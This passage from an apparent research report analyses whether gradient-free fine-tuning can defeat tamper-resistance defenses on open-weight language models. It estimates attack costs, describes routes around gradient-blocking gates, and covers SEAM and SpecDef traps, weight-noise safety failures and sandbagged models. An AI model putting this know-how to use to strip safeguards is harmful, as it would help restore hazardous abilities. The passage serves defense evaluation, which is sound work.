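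LOZO, published in 2025, draws these thin matrices at random. *RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) perturbs only a LoRA add-on, choosing directions that keep the update low-rank. On MNLI, a test like SNLI, LOZO raised the score from MeZO's 56.7% to 61.6%, and RoZO reached 61.7%, all with about 3 gigabytes of memory. MeZO combined with Adam reached 62.6%, but used 7.4 gigabytes.

Song and Li also repeated the 11 tasks on OPT-13B. RoZO beat backpropagation on seven of them and lost on the other four, the same four on which MeZO had fallen short three years earlier.

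| Task | Backpropagation | MeZO, best of three versions | RoZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (whether a speaker is committed to a claim) | 83.9 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.1 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 70.1 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 71.1 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

The first two columns of scores come from Malladi and colleagues. Song and Li's own backpropagation scores were within 0.2 points of these. RoZO has less noise but did no better, which suggests that noisier steps aren't the only cause of the remaining gap. These tasks may require larger changes to the model than finite differences make in a run of this length.

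The developers of each new method ran these comparisons themselves and had an interest in a favorable result. Still, several groups have shown that it is at least possible to train models with more than a billion weights this way.

### Beyond short tasks

How far the result extends is less clear. Nearly all of the tasks above require only a label, a choice between options or a short answer, and most of the OPT runs used only 1,000 examples. *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (Gong and Li, 2025) describes earlier gradient-free training as competitive only for fine-tuning language models with prompts or for extremely sparse models (those with mostly zero weights).

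They extend it to training a small image classifier from scratch, under a privacy guarantee that hides whether any one record was in the training data. However, their method also uses ordinary gradients computed on similar public data. One version searches only among combinations of a few public gradients, which reduces the problem from millions of dimensions to a handful. An attacker can't count on getting useful gradients from a defended model, because the defense corrupts them.

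*Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) covers harder tasks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with models of about 1 to 3 billion weights. Its method also combines first-order and zeroth-order information, so neither hybrid shows that loss values are enough without gradients. Evolution strategies are the more relevant evidence for difficult tasks.

Relearning suppressed knowledge is one of two kinds of harmful fine-tuning considered here, and it looks much like the tasks that MeZO handles, especially when the test is multiple-choice. Without SpecDef, the Llama model in Rosati and colleagues' experiments passed 60% on hazardous biology in 26 to 120 gradient steps. MeZO used between 32 and 100 times as many steps as backpropagation, so at a similar ratio relearning would take roughly 800 to 12,000 finite-difference steps. Most people who could run the model would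 have enough compute for that.

The estimate is crude because those ratios reflect how long the researchers chose to train, and nobody measured how quickly each method reached the same accuracy. It also applies only to an undefended model. Teaching a model to write long harmful answers is further from the tasks in the MeZO literature and could take many more steps.

Finite differences may also damage the model's other abilities. They push every weight at random, which does little harm in directions where the training task's loss is flat, but those directions may matter for other tasks. MeZO's main results are for the task the model was trained on, so they are weak evidence about its other abilities.

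### Flat minima and safety training

Finite differences also affect which solution training finds. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two-point estimator favors solutions where the trace of the Hessian is small. Its proof of how fast the estimator approaches such solutions assumes a convex and sufficiently smooth loss, a condition neural networks don't meet.

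Smoothing gives some intuition for why this happens. Averaging a loss over random perturbations of radius ε raises it by about ½ε² tr H. Suppose a loss has two valleys that both reach zero, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. At a radius of 0.1, smoothing raises the minimum of the sharp valley to 0.5 and that of the flat valley to 0.005, so minimizing the smoothed loss favors the flat valley.

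Finite-difference training may help defenders. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small disturbances to the weights, such as quantization or random noise, make safety-trained models more likely to answer harmful requests. They reasoned that a model in a flatter region would withstand such disturbances better, so they followed 100 steps of ordinary safety training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a short stage of finite-difference training on the layers most sensitive to disturbance.

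The added stage usually helped, but only modestly. With both the weights and the activations stored in 4 bits, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 14.7% to 12.3% according to one automated grader, and from 25.0% to 17.7% according to another. With random noise in the weights, the share fell by about one point according to two graders and rose by about one point according to a third. The reported rates generally move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test requests, so a one-point change would be only three or four answers.

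A better-controlled comparison gave both models 110 steps in total. The researchers trained one with 110 gradient steps and the other with 100 gradient steps followed by 10 finite-difference steps. The second model answered fewer harmful requests under every type of disturbance, averaged over three graders. This is reasonable evidence that the kind of optimizer matters, not just the amount of training. The finite-difference stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the gradient stage, and used about a third as much peak memory.

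Liu and colleagues call using finite differences throughout safety training ineffective, because it converges more slowly and less stably than gradient training. In their theory, as in the analysis above, the reason is that noise in the estimate forces smaller steps.

The main experiments tested only quantization and random noise, which an ordinary user might introduce by accident. Fine-tuning instead moves the weights in a direction chosen to lower the loss on harmful examples. A model could stay safe under almost every random change of a given size and still become harmful after a deliberate change of the same size, because a random direction in billions of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to the harmful one.

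## Can evolution strategies and random weight guesses do it?

Researchers have mostly used finite differences to train language models to choose a label or give a short answer. Evolution strategies have also improved models on math problems that need several lines of working. Random guessing, which perturbs copies of the weights once and keeps those that do well, has produced similar gains without any training steps. The results for evolution strategies and random guessing come from models without defenses against fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about what the random changes improve.

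### How an evolution strategy updates the weights

The evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues used on language models repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of random noise vectors from the standard bell curve, each with one entry per weight.
2. Multiply each noise vector by the perturbation radius, σ, add it to a copy of the weights, and score that copy on a set of questions.
3. Normalize the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
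4. Multiply each noise vector by its normalized score, average the results, and add a small multiple of the average to the weights.

Here is one update for a model with two weights, using four perturbed copies whose scores have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Copy | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Score | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 20 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 20 | −1 |
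| C | 1.5 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 40 | 1 |

For weight 1, noise times normalized score gives 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 0.75, so the update raises it. For weight 2, the products are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which average zero, so it stays the same. The copies that scored well tended to have a higher first weight, while the second weight had no consistent relation to the score.

Subtracting the mean serves the same purpose as the second probe in a two-point estimate. If all four copies had scored 1,000 points higher, the raw scores would be almost identical and the unnormalized update would be mostly noise, but the normalized update would not change.

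MeZO tries one random direction per step, while an evolution strategy tries dozens or more. An evolution strategy also optimizes the smoothed score itself instead of approximating the slope at the current weights, so it can use whatever radius works.

The score can be anything computable from the model's outputs, such as the share of correct answers or the length of a reply. Reinforcement learning can also train on such scores, by making the words of high-scoring answers more likely. But it needs backpropagation, so against a defended model it would run into the same corrupted gradient as ordinary fine-tuning.

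### Training billions of weights with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues trained every weight of seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 45 from 2, 5 and 7 as (2 + 7) × 5. Each run used 30 perturbed copies per update, a radius of 0.001 and 500 updates. The table compares the accuracy of the evolution strategy with the best of three reinforcement-learning runs, one using PPO and two using GRPO.

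| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. But the tuning covered only four combinations of settings, so a more careful search might have narrowed the gap.

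Qiu and colleagues allowed every method the same total number of answers to training questions, and the evolution strategy usually needed less than 20% of that total to match reinforcement learning's final accuracy. They don't report GPU-hours, but each run scored 15,000 perturbed copies of the model (30 × 500), or 3 million answers if every copy answered all 200 training questions.

A population of 30 is surprisingly small, since earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies to train networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a language model may be a low-dimensional problem, in which only a few directions in the weights matter. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) cites supporting evidence from the TinyLoRA method, which needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer trainable weights to learn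 from a reward than to learn from example answers. Low dimensionality would explain the small population, just as a low effective rank would explain MeZO, but nobody has directly confirmed either explanation.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give shorter answers, using only two example questions and a score based on length. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced a model that scored well by answering in short strings of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty, and at similar scores its answers stayed closer to the original model's. That would help an attacker, who needs a working model.

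*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports more modest results. It compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on math problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On grade-school problems, the two methods typically tied at k = 2 and the evolution strategy led at higher k, so reinforcement learning was generally competitive when the model had only one try.

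With enough tries, some of the original models overtook their reinforcement-learning versions. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few kinds of successful answer, and the models had lost some correct answers they had occasionally given before. The models trained by evolution strategies stayed ahead of the originals at every number of tries, k, up to 128, so evolution strategies seem to preserve more of what the starting model can do. An attacker would start from the defended model, though, so the method would preserve whatever the defender left in it.

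### Making large populations cheap

Scoring many perturbed copies is slow on a graphics processor, which is fastest when it multiplies one matrix by a large batch of inputs. If every copy has its own weights, the processor has to load a different matrix for each copy and uses it only briefly.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, get around this with a method called EGGROLL. It builds each copy's perturbation from two thin matrices, A and B, as in the low-rank estimators described earlier. For an input u and a shared weight matrix M, a copy's output is

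uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ

The processor can compute uMᵀ for all the copies at once, because they share M. The second term differs for each copy but takes little computation. Sarkar and colleagues report training speeds more than a hundred times higher at large population sizes, and up to 91% of the speed of running the unperturbed model. The updates can still change the weights in any direction, because each one averages many different low-rank perturbations.

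They tested EGGROLL on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. These models suit population search because they leave more memory for extra copies of the model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

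The largest model they fine-tuned had 14 billion weights. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, or 384 processor-hours, its accuracy on a 2025 high-school math competition rose from 7% to 33%. On a harder competition it rose only from 11% to 13%. The run used far more computing than the fine-tuning attacks described earlier, but only a tiny fraction of the amount needed to pretrain a model of this size.

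Pretraining from scratch is much harder for gradient-free search. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2, which they compare to MeZO, did much worse than larger ones given the same text. The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a small transformer trained with backpropagation, but it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Both scores are poor for a language model, and the two networks had different designs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method trains better. The effect of population size is more useful, because it suggests that a search with few samples per step works only on a model that has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

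Sarkar and colleagues also prove a result relevant to hidden gradients. For a model with d weights, the evolution-strategy update converges to the ordinary gradient if the radius σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows. If σ is larger, the update can differ from the gradient by an amount that grows with σ²d, because it also depends on the loss further from the current weights.

A very small radius would therefore give an attacker roughly the gradient that the defender has corrupted, as the narrow probes did on the staircase. The theorem doesn't establish whether a radius of 0.001 is wide enough to avoid this in a real model, because it describes how σ must shrink as d grows, assuming the overall size of the weights stays fixed.

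### Guessing the weights at random

Gan and Isola (2026) dropped the repeated updates in *Neural Thickets*. They made 1,000 copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, added random noise with a radius of 0.005 to each copy, and measured how many copies did better than the original on three math tasks. Solution density is their term for the share of copies that improve accuracy by at least a given margin.

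The density rose steadily with model size, whichever margin Gan and Isola chose. Small models were near a local peak, where almost any random change made them worse. Large models had many better versions nearby, and on some tasks most random changes helped. Gan and Isola call these surroundings a thicket.

Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including math, programming, story writing and chemistry. The perturbations that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this specialization increased with model size.

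A toy experiment suggests that thickets come from varied pretraining, which seems to put many different abilities within reach of a small random change. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 random perturbations of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the perturbed copies came close to continuing the line. After pretraining on several types of curve, the copies continued it in many different ways, and the best of them fit well. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect and had little room to improve.

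RandOpt makes up to 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, scores each on a small set of examples and keeps the best 50. It answers a new question by taking the most common answer among those 50 copies. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with up to 8 billion weights. One run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors, or about 11 processor-hours, and reached 70% on Countdown.

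The comparison favors RandOpt because most of the other methods answered each question only once. When Gan and Isola gave the PPO, GRPO and evolution-strategy models 50 votes each, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt was much weaker with one copy than with 50.

One reason may be that copies are selected partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 copies all have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors on a 200-question test. The best will score about 61% by chance, but only about 50% on new questions. Voting among 50 copies depends less on any one lucky score and also cancels errors the copies don't share.

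RandOpt reached 86.7% on grade-school math with a 3-billion-weight model, but part of the gain came from formatting rather than reasoning. Fixing the format of answers that were already correct accounted for 19.0 points, and solving problems that the original model got wrong accounted for 12.3.

### What the random changes find

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. On OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, full RandOpt raised Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing only one component in the first layer produced at least 85% of that gain.

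Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it gives every word in its vocabulary before picking the next one. To make each ensemble member, they drew a random number for each word and added it to that word's logit at every step, which made some words slightly more likely relative to others. Adding 0.5 to a word's logit, for example, multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged word by about 1.65. They made many such members, kept the best 50 and had them vote, as in RandOpt.

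Random biases beat weight perturbation in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and came within 0.6 points in the other two, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. In a stricter comparison with 5,000 guesses for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task. Random biases did better on three of the other six pairs and worse on three.

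The table gives OLMo-3's accuracy with 50 votes per question. Weight perturbation selected from 5,000 guesses and output bias from 1,000, while ordinary sampling used a vote over 50 answers from the unmodified model, with no selection.

| Task | Original model, one answer | Weight perturbation | Output bias | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Grade-school math | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
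| Competition math | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |

For a strong model, most of the gain seems to come from trying varied answers and voting on them. Selection matters more for weaker models, because it removes bad members before the vote. Dufour and colleagues accept that the surrounding weights may still have useful structure, but RandOpt's accuracy can be explained without it. Their critique applies less to evolution strategies, which produce a single model and, in the Countdown results of Qiu and colleagues, improved it without voting.

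*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers another reason why small changes are enough. They trained LoRA add-ons for 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks on 18 language models, then split each change into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement. They next trained only a constant shift, one fixed vector added at each layer, which averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

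A constant shift can't compute anything about a particular question, so the original network must have done that computation. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability and needed only the shift to use it, and they offer this as an explanation for thickets. In their tests, the constant part kept the smallest share of the gain (74%) on arbitrary rules that the models could not have known in advance, such as a letter cipher.

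They trained their shifts with gradients, so the work doesn't show that gradient-free search could find them. But the shift for a 1.5-billion-weight model has about 40,000 numbers, fewer than each of the ImageNet pictures that SPSA attacked successfully. If a shift that small could undo a safeguard, the number of dimensions would be much less of an obstacle than in a search over all the weights.

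### From undefended to defended weights

These experiments mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Like the MeZO results, they are therefore more relevant to relearning than to defenses against learning something new. Gan and Isola leave open how far random guessing can go beyond the original model's abilities, and their gains leveled off as they added guesses.

If evolution strategies worked as well on a defended model as they do on undefended ones, the defense would fail by the field's standard, since a few hundred processor-hours is far less than retraining takes. The number of random guesses an attacker needs depends directly on the solution density. If one copy in 1,000 recovers the suppressed ability, 3,000 guesses have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the defense lowers the density to one in a million, the attacker needs 3 million guesses for the same chance.

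Nobody appears to have published a measurement of solution density around weights hardened against fine-tuning, and it could plausibly be higher or lower than around undefended weights. Thickets seem to be a by-product of pretraining, and no one had tried to remove them from the models that Gan and Isola studied. TAR trains against simulated attacks, which could also thin out the nearby solutions that random search would find. But those attacks follow gradients, and a random perturbation moves in an almost unrelated direction, so a thicket could survive. A defense that inflates curvature may also hinder the attacker, because random noise could break the model before the search finds a solution.

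The closest evidence concerns weaker safeguards. Liu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights of safety-trained models made them more likely to answer harmful requests, so at least some nearby weights were less safe. Gan and Isola discuss a proposal by Tice and colleagues that random noise can restore the performance of sandbagged models, which are trained to do badly on purpose. Gan and Isola don't think sandbagging explains their own results, because OLMo-3 also improved and its published training data and methods show no sign of sandbagging. But if unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it, an unlearned model resembles a sandbagged one.

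An evolution strategy also needs score differences that reflect real differences between the copies. If suppressed knowledge leaves every copy guessing on a multiple-choice test, the differences in accuracy come from chance and the weighted average is noise. A finer score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, might still show a trend. The smallest Qwen model in the Countdown experiments improved from 0.1% to 14.4%, so a search can succeed from a very low starting score, but that model was weak and nobody had suppressed its abilities.

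Voting is awkward for an attacker because the copies can vote on a letter or a number, but not easily on a page of instructions. Gan and Isola showed that someone can train a single model to imitate the 50 voters, but this takes ordinary fine-tuning, which a defended model would obstruct. The attacker would have to train an undefended model on the voters' answers instead.

These limits matter less to an evaluator, because the usual tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple choice. An evaluator would still need fresh questions for the final score, since the best of 1,000 copies guessing at random could score about 35% on a 200-question test, compared with an expected 25%. Experiments by Dufour and colleagues suggest also applying random output biases to the frozen defended model as a control. If those biases recover as much knowledge as weight perturbation does, the evaluator learns nothing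 about nearby weight settings, because the model could already produce the answers.

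## Does a defense hide the gradient or change the loss itself?

Gradient-free search can train large undefended models, but whether it gets past a defense depends on why fine-tuning failed. If backpropagation computes a slope that doesn't match the loss, the search can estimate the real slope from loss values. If the loss itself is hard to descend, the search produces a noisy estimate of the same unhelpful slope that backpropagation computes.

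There are no published tests, so the worked examples below and the predictions about how each defense would respond to gradient-free search were derived for this report. The descriptions of how the defenses work and how they performed come from the papers named.

### A slope hidden by rounding

Take one weight w and the loss

L(w) = ½(q(w) − 1)²

where q rounds w down to the nearest 0.01. The earlier staircase example rounded the loss, while this one rounds the weight, as happens when someone stores a model with fewer digits.

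At w = 0.005 the rounded weight is 0 and the loss is 0.5. A slightly larger or smaller w also rounds to 0, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent never changes w.

A two-point probe with a radius of 0.1 measures the loss at 0.105 and −0.095. These weights round to 0.10 and −0.10, where the losses are 0.405 and 0.605, so the estimated slope is −1. This is close to −0.995, the slope at w = 0.005 without rounding. One step with a step size of 1 moves w to 1.005, which rounds to 1, where the loss is zero.

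A probe with a radius of 0.001 measures the loss at 0.006 and 0.004. Both round to 0, so the estimated slope is zero too.

### A gate on the backward pass

The null-space defense from Huang and colleagues hides the gradient more directly. It adds two components after the model's last layer. For each word, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The first component multiplies h by the number s = hWhᵀ, where W is a fixed matrix. The second, the inverse adapter, computes s from the result and divides by it to recover h.

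The defender builds W from the hidden states of harmful examples. W responds only to directions that those states don't use, so hW is close to zero on harmful text and usually larger on harmless text. Every term in the first component's derivative contains hW, so that component's gradient nearly vanishes on harmful text.

But the inverse adapter undoes this as well. Suppose h is the single number 2 and W is 0.001. The first component outputs 0.001 × 2³ = 0.008, and its slope is 3 × 0.001 × 2² = 0.012. The inverse adapter turns 0.008 back into 2, and its slope is 1/0.012, or about 83. Backpropagation multiplies the two slopes and gets 1. Because the pair leaves h unchanged, it also leaves the gradient unchanged.

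The blocking therefore has to come from an extra rule. Huang and colleagues add a gate that sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio of the length of hW to the length of h falls below a threshold. They explain that finite-precision arithmetic leaves small leftover gradients, which backpropagation can amplify. The gate affects only the backward pass, so the zero gradient it produces is not the slope of any function the model computes.

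Probes of the loss would measure a slope close to the original model's, even at a small radius. On 500 harmless test inputs, the model with the inverse adapter always chose the same next word as the original, and its hidden states differed by less than 0.3%. Measurements on harmful text could be noisier, because s is close to zero there and dividing by a small number magnifies rounding errors. A somewhat wider radius would reduce the effect of that noise.

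In ordinary fine-tuning tests, the defended models' attack success rate did not change in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. On one benchmark, fine-tuning raised the rate of an undefended Qwen3-14B from 4% to 55%, while the defended model stayed at 4%. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the attack used harmful examples that the defender had already used to build W or set the threshold. If the gate zeroes the gradient of every example, training has almost nothing to act on.

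On the hardest dataset, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen3-14B and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples outside the blocked region can still produce gradients, and that enough updates from them can break the defense.

The defense relies on the provider to protect the added components from tampering. Gradient-free search would change only the open weights, using a forward pass that works normally, so it looks like the most direct way around the gate.

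If the provider's protection fails, however, gradient-free search is unnecessary, because anyone who controls the training software can skip the two components in the backward pass, as BPDA did for classifiers that cleaned up their inputs. Gradient-free search is useful here only if the provider can protect the backward pass but can't stop people from running the model and changing its weights.

### A loss that is really steep

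The second worked example has two weights:

L(u, v) = ½ × 10⁴ × u² + ½(v − 1)²

The curvature is 10,000 along u and 1 along v. Gradient descent starts at (0.01, 0) with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The first step takes u exactly to zero. The error in v then shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so reducing it tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. Raising the learning rate would help little, because the stability limit is only twice this value.

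At (0, 0), u is already correct, and the two-point method's best expected drop in loss per step is |g|² / [2(tr H + 2h)], as derived earlier. The gradient has length 1, the curvatures add up to 10,001, and the curvature along the gradient is 1, so the best expected drop is 1/20,006, or about 0.00005. If both curvatures were 1, it would be 1/8, or 0.125, which is about 2,500 times as large.

The two-point method makes so little progress because every random direction includes some movement along u, where even a small move raises the loss sharply. A gradient step at the same point with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ lowers the loss by about 0.0001, about twice as much as a two-point step. Increasing the smoothing radius doesn't help, because smoothing this loss only adds a constant.

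The gradient is accurate everywhere in this example. Gradient-free search inherits the steepness because the steepness is a property of the loss values themselves.

### Steepness depends on how the weights are written

The steepness in this example depends on the units of u. Replacing u with u′ = 100u leaves the function unchanged but rewrites the loss as ½u′² + ½(v − 1)². Both curvatures are now 1, so a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum.

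In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that rescaling a model's weights without changing its outputs makes gradient descent act as it would on the original weights with a different step size in each direction. In their experiments, such rescaling could erase or even reverse the difference in relearning speed between a model trained without hazardous material and one trained with it. A measured slowdown can therefore reflect how the weights are scaled rather than what information the model contains.

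The same holds on average for a gradient-free search that adds equal noise to every weight. A nudge of a given size in u′ is 100 times smaller in u, and converting the update back to u divides by 100 again, so the step along u shrinks by a factor of 10,000, as it does for gradient descent. Rescaling can help or hurt both methods, but it gives neither an advantage over the other.

SpecDef deliberately chooses bad units. For a gradient-free search, the trouble comes from noise in the layer that SpecDef inserts to cancel the enlargement.

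Suppose the enlarged direction is (1, 1) and the multiplier is 1,000. The layer that shrinks this direction by 1,000 and leaves (1, −1) alone has 0.5005 in both diagonal entries and −0.4995 in both off-diagonal entries. For the input (1,000, 1,000), its first output is 500.5 − 499.5 = 1. Adding 0.001, the radius Qiu and colleagues used in their evolution strategy, to one entry in the first row changes that output from 1 to 2. In a layer without the enlargement, the same addition would change an output of 1 by about 0.001.

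The usable radius therefore has to shrink by a factor of about the multiplier. For a multiplier of 1,000, it would be about 10⁻⁶. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a nudge of 10⁻⁶ still changes the stored number. For a multiplier of 100,000, the radius would be about 10⁻⁸, and rounding would erase most of the nudges. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, the entries 0.5005 and 0.4995 both round to 0.5, so the output is 0 instead of 1 before any search begins. This may be why quantization immediately broke the defended models in the tests by Rosati and colleagues.

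An attacker could switch to 64-bit numbers, whose gaps near 0.5 are about 10⁻¹⁶, but this would use more memory and slow the arithmetic. Limited precision therefore makes the search harder but doesn't rule it out. With a radius small enough for the model to keep working, the probes would measure the steep loss accurately, and the attacker would face the same limit on step size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

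### Weights that pretraining never touched

Another defense relies on curvature that the developer leaves in place during pretraining. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the developer runs a short warm-up, picks the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, and trains only those. The other 30% keep their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, which is the list of weights it trained. Someone who fine-tunes without the mask changes both the trained and untrained weights. The aim is to make all unauthorized fine-tuning less effective, whether or not it is harmful.

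The argument assumes that the loss is fairly flat along the trained weights and curves upward along the untrained ones. Moving the untrained weights should then raise the loss and cancel some of the benefit of fine-tuning. The proof expands the pretraining loss around the released weights and shows that the curvature term is positive.

According to the proof sketch, the slope term has no guaranteed sign. Nobody has optimized the untrained weights, so the loss probably decreases in some of their directions. With a small enough step, the slope outweighs the curvature, and fine-tuning could use those weights to lower the loss. The theory also defines success by the pretraining loss, while a person who fine-tunes cares about the new task.

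In their experiments, the mask gave partial protection. They pretrained small models of about 1.1 billion weights with and without the mask, then fine-tuned all the weights. On movie-review sentiment, the ordinary model rose from 50.7% to 83.1% and the masked one from 50.8% to 76.0%, so the masked model gained more than three-quarters as much. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the ordinary model rose from 50.6% to 79.4% and the masked one only from 50.7% to 63.8%. Both models started near chance, so it is unclear how a more capable model would respond.

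This design leaves backpropagation intact, so gradient-free search has no hidden gradient to recover. A search that adds noise to every weight also changes the untrained ones, and it can't exclude them without the mask. If the loss curves upward along those weights, the noise raises it, as movement along u did in the steep example.

### How SEAM sets its trap

SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, lets the harmful loss fall but makes the fall damage the model's other abilities.

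SEAM trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between the gradient on harmful data, gₐ, and the gradient on harmless data, g_b. This similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For example, let gₐ = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is −0.8. An attacker's gradient step on harmful data with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the first weight by −0.1, which lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by 0.08.

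SEAM's training loss has three parts:

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × L_trap

L_trap is the cosine similarity. L_unlearn pushes the harmful loss up, which lengthens the attacker's path and gives the trap more steps to do damage. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the harmful loss, because raising it without restraint would ruin the model before release. L_refuse trains the model to answer the same harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o.

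Reducing the cosine similarity requires differentiating a function of gradients, and the exact calculation involves the Hessian. SEAM estimates the result by moving the weights a distance of 0.001 in a chosen direction and measuring how much each gradient changes. Like a gradient-free attacker, the defender has to choose this radius carefully. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a radius of 10⁻⁶, or of 0.01 or more, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap.

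### What SEAM does to an attacker

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score on the model's answers, and ability is the average accuracy on four standard benchmarks. Before the attack, both models scored about 51% on ability and 5 or less on harmfulness.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
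|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

Weak attacks left the SEAM model safe, and strong ones reduced its output to strings of disconnected short words. Without the trap term, attacks barely affected general ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse. Without the unlearning term, the collapse was milder. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks, scoring 94.4% on movie-review sentiment after fine-tuning, against 94.0% for the undefended model, whereas SpecDef does not spare harmless fine-tuning in this way.

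Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and ability stays above 30%. None of the attacks they compared on Llama-2-7B met this standard, including attacks with LoRA, a different optimizer and ten times as much data. But in their tests on other models, the defended Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with 40.4% ability, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 with 35.5%. Llama-2-7B also reached 11.7 with 49.7% when the attack used kinds of harm that were not in the defense's training data. These three harmfulness scores are far below those of undefended models, which usually approach 80, but all three results count as successful attacks by the paper's standard.

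SEAM changes only the values of the weights, so backpropagation still runs through an ordinary model and computes the true gradient of the harmful loss. A two-point estimate with a small radius equals that gradient on average, so following the estimate raises the harmless loss just as following the backpropagated gradient does.

Selecting among randomly nudged copies of the model runs into the same problem. For small random nudges, the correlation between the changes in the harmful and harmless losses equals the cosine similarity of their gradients. If the gradients were perpendicular, a quarter of all nudges would lower both losses. At a similarity of −0.8, only about 10% would, and at −0.99 about 2%. At these negative similarities, a search that picks copies by their harmful score alone would mostly pick copies with worse general ability.

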